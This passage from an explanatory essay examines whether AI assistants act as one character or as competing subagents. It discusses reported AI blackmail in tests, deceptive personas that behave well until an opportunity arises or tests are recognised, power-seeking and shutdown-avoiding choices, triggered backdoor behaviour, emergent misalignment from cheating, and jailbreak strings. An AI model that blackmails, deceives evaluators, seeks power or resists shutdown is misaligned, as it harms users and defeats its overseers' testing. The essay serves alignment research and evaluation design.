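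A clean record therefore bounds the failure rate only for conversations like the tests. In the blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in 180 runs, which is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to 1.7%. When they removed the model's recognition that the scenario was fake, the rate rose to 7%. We can't tell from this rate whether the model gave a weight of 0.07 to a ruthless character or wrote as one character who gives in to temptation 7% of the time.

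A published rate is also an average over prompts, which may differ greatly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

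If each of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, asking them all once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. If instead one question always produces a harmful reply and the others never do, the average rate is the same but a failure is certain. In either case, a test that asks 300 of the questions once each has about a 3% chance of finding a failure. Repeating the same 300 questions enough times would eventually reveal a failure in the first case, but in the second it would do so only if the question that produces harmful replies were among them.

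Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from small tests. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test of up to 1,000 queries and extend it to as many as 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, put to Claude models from 2024, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. The method works under either picture, but it assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. A character or subagent that recognises tests would exploit that assumption.

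### Whether good behaviour is reassuring

The Waluigi argument is strongest for a character who behaves well only until some opportunity arises. Suppose a sincere assistant and a deceptive one would write the same replies until then. Each good reply multiplies both their weights by the same factor, so even a thousand good replies leave the odds between them unchanged.

Training can even make the deceiver more probable. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.5 on a sincere assistant, 0.1 on a deceptive one and 0.4 on an openly rude one. If training against rudeness eliminates the rude assistant, the other two share all the weight, and the deceiver's portion rises from 0.1 to 0.167. The odds between them stay at five to one, because a grader who sees only the replies rewards both characters alike.

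Most deceptive characters would sometimes give themselves away. If one does so in 1% of replies, a hundred clean replies lower the probability that this character is the author from 0.1 to 0.04, and five hundred lower it to less than 0.001. Good behaviour is therefore evidence against characters who would probably have slipped by now, but not against one who is waiting for a rare occasion.

Nardo conjectured that a conversation can shift from a good character to a bad one but not back, because one rude reply can rule out a polite character, while a rude character remains possible after any polite reply.

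Even if that is right, conversations need not tend to end badly. When an ideal model samples its own replies, a deceiver that starts with a probability of 0.1 can take over at most one conversation in ten, as in the example of Bob, who hates croissants.

Real models can depart from this ideal, for example if they consider only recent text. Suppose the deceiver slips in 20% of his replies, and the model considers only the last ten. However long he behaves well, the weight the model gives him can't fall below about 0.012, which leaves a 0.24% chance of a slip at each reply. Over a thousand replies, the chance of at least one slip is about 91%. If he then stays openly bad, the recent text will keep confirming it, and the conversation will be stuck. Nardo accepted this version, which a reader proposed, but conceded that the bad turn isn't inevitable, since a conversation can get stuck in other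 ways, such as repeating one word forever.

Observations from that time don't settle the matter. Nardo pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in several published conversations in early 2023 and stayed hostile in them. But people are more likely to publish a conversation that stays hostile than one that recovers. Another reader got ChatGPT to break its rules once, and it behaved well again on later requests.

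Nardo claimed that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, because a detailed character takes a lot of information to specify, while its opposite takes only a little more. This may be true of a chatbot with a long list of unusual rules. But the short essay *thoughts on the waluigi effect* argues that it shouldn't hold for simple traits when both the trait and its opposite are already common in the training text. A base model's training text contains plenty of rudeness, so training the model to be polite hardly needs to teach it what rudeness is.

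A subagent can also hold back until the right opportunity arises, but unlike the deceptive character, it is present in every conversation. If testers stage that opportunity a thousand times, a deceiver with a weight of 0.1 will take it about a hundred times, while a subagent that values it enough to outbid its rivals will take it nearly every time. Testers need to write the prompt carefully, because it is also evidence about which character is present. A prompt that mentions unguarded passwords and absent supervisors resembles the opening of a thriller and could raise the deceiver's weight well above 0.1.

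### Better evidence about the Assistant

If a model gives too much weight to the wrong characters, developers can give it better evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues point out that fiction contains many bad role models for AI systems, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. In one of their examples, a researcher starts Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model states the goal as "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, a stock example in writing about AI disasters.

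In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such portrayals affect how models behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents about AI or menacing non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the main training text. For two more, they added to the ordinary text about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

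The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
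|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most informative result, because the model had read no documents written for those scenarios. Adding good examples also helped more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on the filtered text had read almost nothing about how an AI behaves under such pressure.

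The effect lasted through post-training. When the researchers also prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only near the end of base training gave most of the benefit. The models trained with these documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

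One result doesn't fit the simplest version of the evidence account. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Post-training may more easily lower a bad character's weight in the mixture when the model represents that character clearly. Developers therefore can't predict a finished assistant's behaviour just from the number of bad characters in its training text.

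The good documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful examples. A strong prior on a good Assistant ought to help, though enough harmful examples can overturn any prior. The results are also limited because the models were small and their post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach reasoning. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task.

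Later work suggests that evidence about the Assistant doesn't have to come from text about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on synthetic stories about people with particular quirks and then tested the Assistant in ordinary chat. The Assistant picked up quirks more often from characters who resembled it. It also stated preferences that the characters had shown only through body language. We would expect this if the network treats a similar character as evidence about the Assistant. Harmful behaviour can be picked up this way too, as some stories gave the Assistant bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger.

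Developers also have to consider what a reply they train for implies about the character who gives it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the chatbot to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. Both replies protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

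### Dealing with competing parts

If the problem is a part with its own aims, evidence about the Assistant may not help much, because it doesn't change what the part stands to gain. The remedies are closer to those for a divided person. A developer could try to merge the aims into one, reduce the conflict between them, or suppress one of them. Internal Family Systems therapy, for example, keeps a person's parts distinct and tries to bring them into harmony.

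In Humphrys's creature, reducing the conflict between two agents has a different effect from suppressing one of them. When the berries grow beside the nest, Food's bid against Hide falls from 6 to 1. This is a kind of bargain, since each agent achieves most of its goal. If the designer instead fixed Hide's bid at 7, Food would stop winning. But Food would still expect as much reward from the berries as before, so if their value doubled, it would bid 12 and win. A suppressed agent can therefore seem absent but still take control when more is at stake.

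Something like this may have happened in a language model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which involve taking actions as well as answering questions.

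The training may have suppressed a bad part, which then found another outlet, or it may have taught the model only that the Assistant behaves well in chats. Another result from the same experiment favours the second explanation. When the researchers used additional documents to break the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general, the emergent misalignment disappeared. Those documents changed what cheating implied about the Assistant but did nothing to satisfy or suppress a rival part.

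Each remedy can fail or do harm if the other view is correct. Suppose developers try to bargain with a deceptive character who is only one possible author of the text, with a probability of 0.1. Their offer can't change how well he explains the text so far, and a conversation that reads like a negotiation with a deceiver may make him more probable. If the deceiver is instead a real subagent, documents about admirable AI systems might only teach it how such systems talk.

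The two views can also be combined, because a single author may have conflicting motives. In a discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about persona-based plans for superintelligent AI, one reader worried that training might favour a persona who resents its work but represses the feeling. The resentment could surface once the model came to believe it was too powerful to care what people thought. The model could be quite certain who its author is, and the conflict would be within that author.

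### What to examine and whom to blame

Marks and colleagues argue that if the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour, then aligning the system only requires giving the Assistant safe intentions. This would make alignment much easier, because dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The network would represent these traits in the Assistant much as it does in human characters, so researchers could learn to detect them from the many human examples in its training text.

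Even without a hidden agent, an Assistant with perfect intentions would be unsafe if the network couldn't reliably keep writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues, who used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. A character would have no obvious reason to become more willing to help after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the network itself, and compare their effect to getting a story's author drunk. They also mention that chatbots asked to repeat one word many times have eventually lapsed into text resembling their training data, which no helpful person would do.

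The mechanism that sets the weights can also fail when nothing is wrong with any persona, as with the router that switches from Alice to Bob when a user asks about the 2024 Olympics. To find the fault, testers would have to check whether the system's apparent knowledge or character changed with the subject, because interviewing either persona alone would not reveal it.

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises an objection that applies even if personas fully explain how today's models behave. A base model's training data contains nothing written by a kind, superintelligent being, so a model that becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning will have to extrapolate the Assistant's values far beyond any example. The essay argues that people's values develop by a different process, so the model's values are unlikely to end up matching theirs. One reader replied that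 people who enhanced their own intelligence would lack such examples too. Another expected the motives strengthened by post-training to persist as the model improved. The objection is serious for systems far beyond today's, but it gives little reason to neglect the Assistant's character now, since a bad character would be a worse starting point for extrapolation.

The views also differ over what to hold responsible. We blame Leontius for staring at the corpses even if only his appetite wanted to look, because one person contains all the parts and has to live with what they do. A crook with a weight of 0.01 in a bank's chatbot doesn't exist in the ninety-nine in a hundred conversations that the adviser writes, and nobody can correct him between conversations. Blaming him or the adviser would achieve nothing. It makes more sense to hold responsible the developers who trained the weights and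 the bank that put the chatbot in front of customers, because they can change what it does. They need to examine the whole system, since the bank's customers deal with all of it.

### Precautions that suit both pictures

Developers can act before they know which view is right. If graders reward flattery, the graders should stop. That removes a reason for training to favour a flattering persona, as well as whatever a flattering subagent had to gain.

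People who hold either view should also be wary of training a model to deny a state it otherwise seems to have. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to say it has no emotions. The network might infer that the Assistant has them and is lying. Someone who believes in subagents would object that the training hides a subagent without changing what it wants. Both would prefer the developer to address whatever produces the emotional replies.

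Another shared precaution is to keep the model's internal activity within its normal range. Lu and colleagues restricted activity along the Assistant Axis to a fixed range. This made models more stable when conversations became emotional, when they discussed their own nature, and when users tried to draw out a harmful persona. Under the single-author picture, the limit stops a conversation from shifting too much weight to an unusual character. Under the subagent picture, it could suppress a rival subagent, with the usual risk that the rival persists. The limit can't be the only safeguard, because some harmful characters may lie within the permitted range.

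Finally, developers can run each test many times, and can also vary the prompt, the stakes and the signs that someone is watching. Repeating one prompt can reveal an author that rarely appears, and raising the stakes can reveal a subagent that stays quiet when it has little to gain. Neither method finds everything, so a chatbot that gives financial advice shouldn't be able to move a customer's money unless someone checks the transfer. That limit protects the customer whether a dishonest author writes the whole conversation or a dishonest subagent influences only one recommendation.
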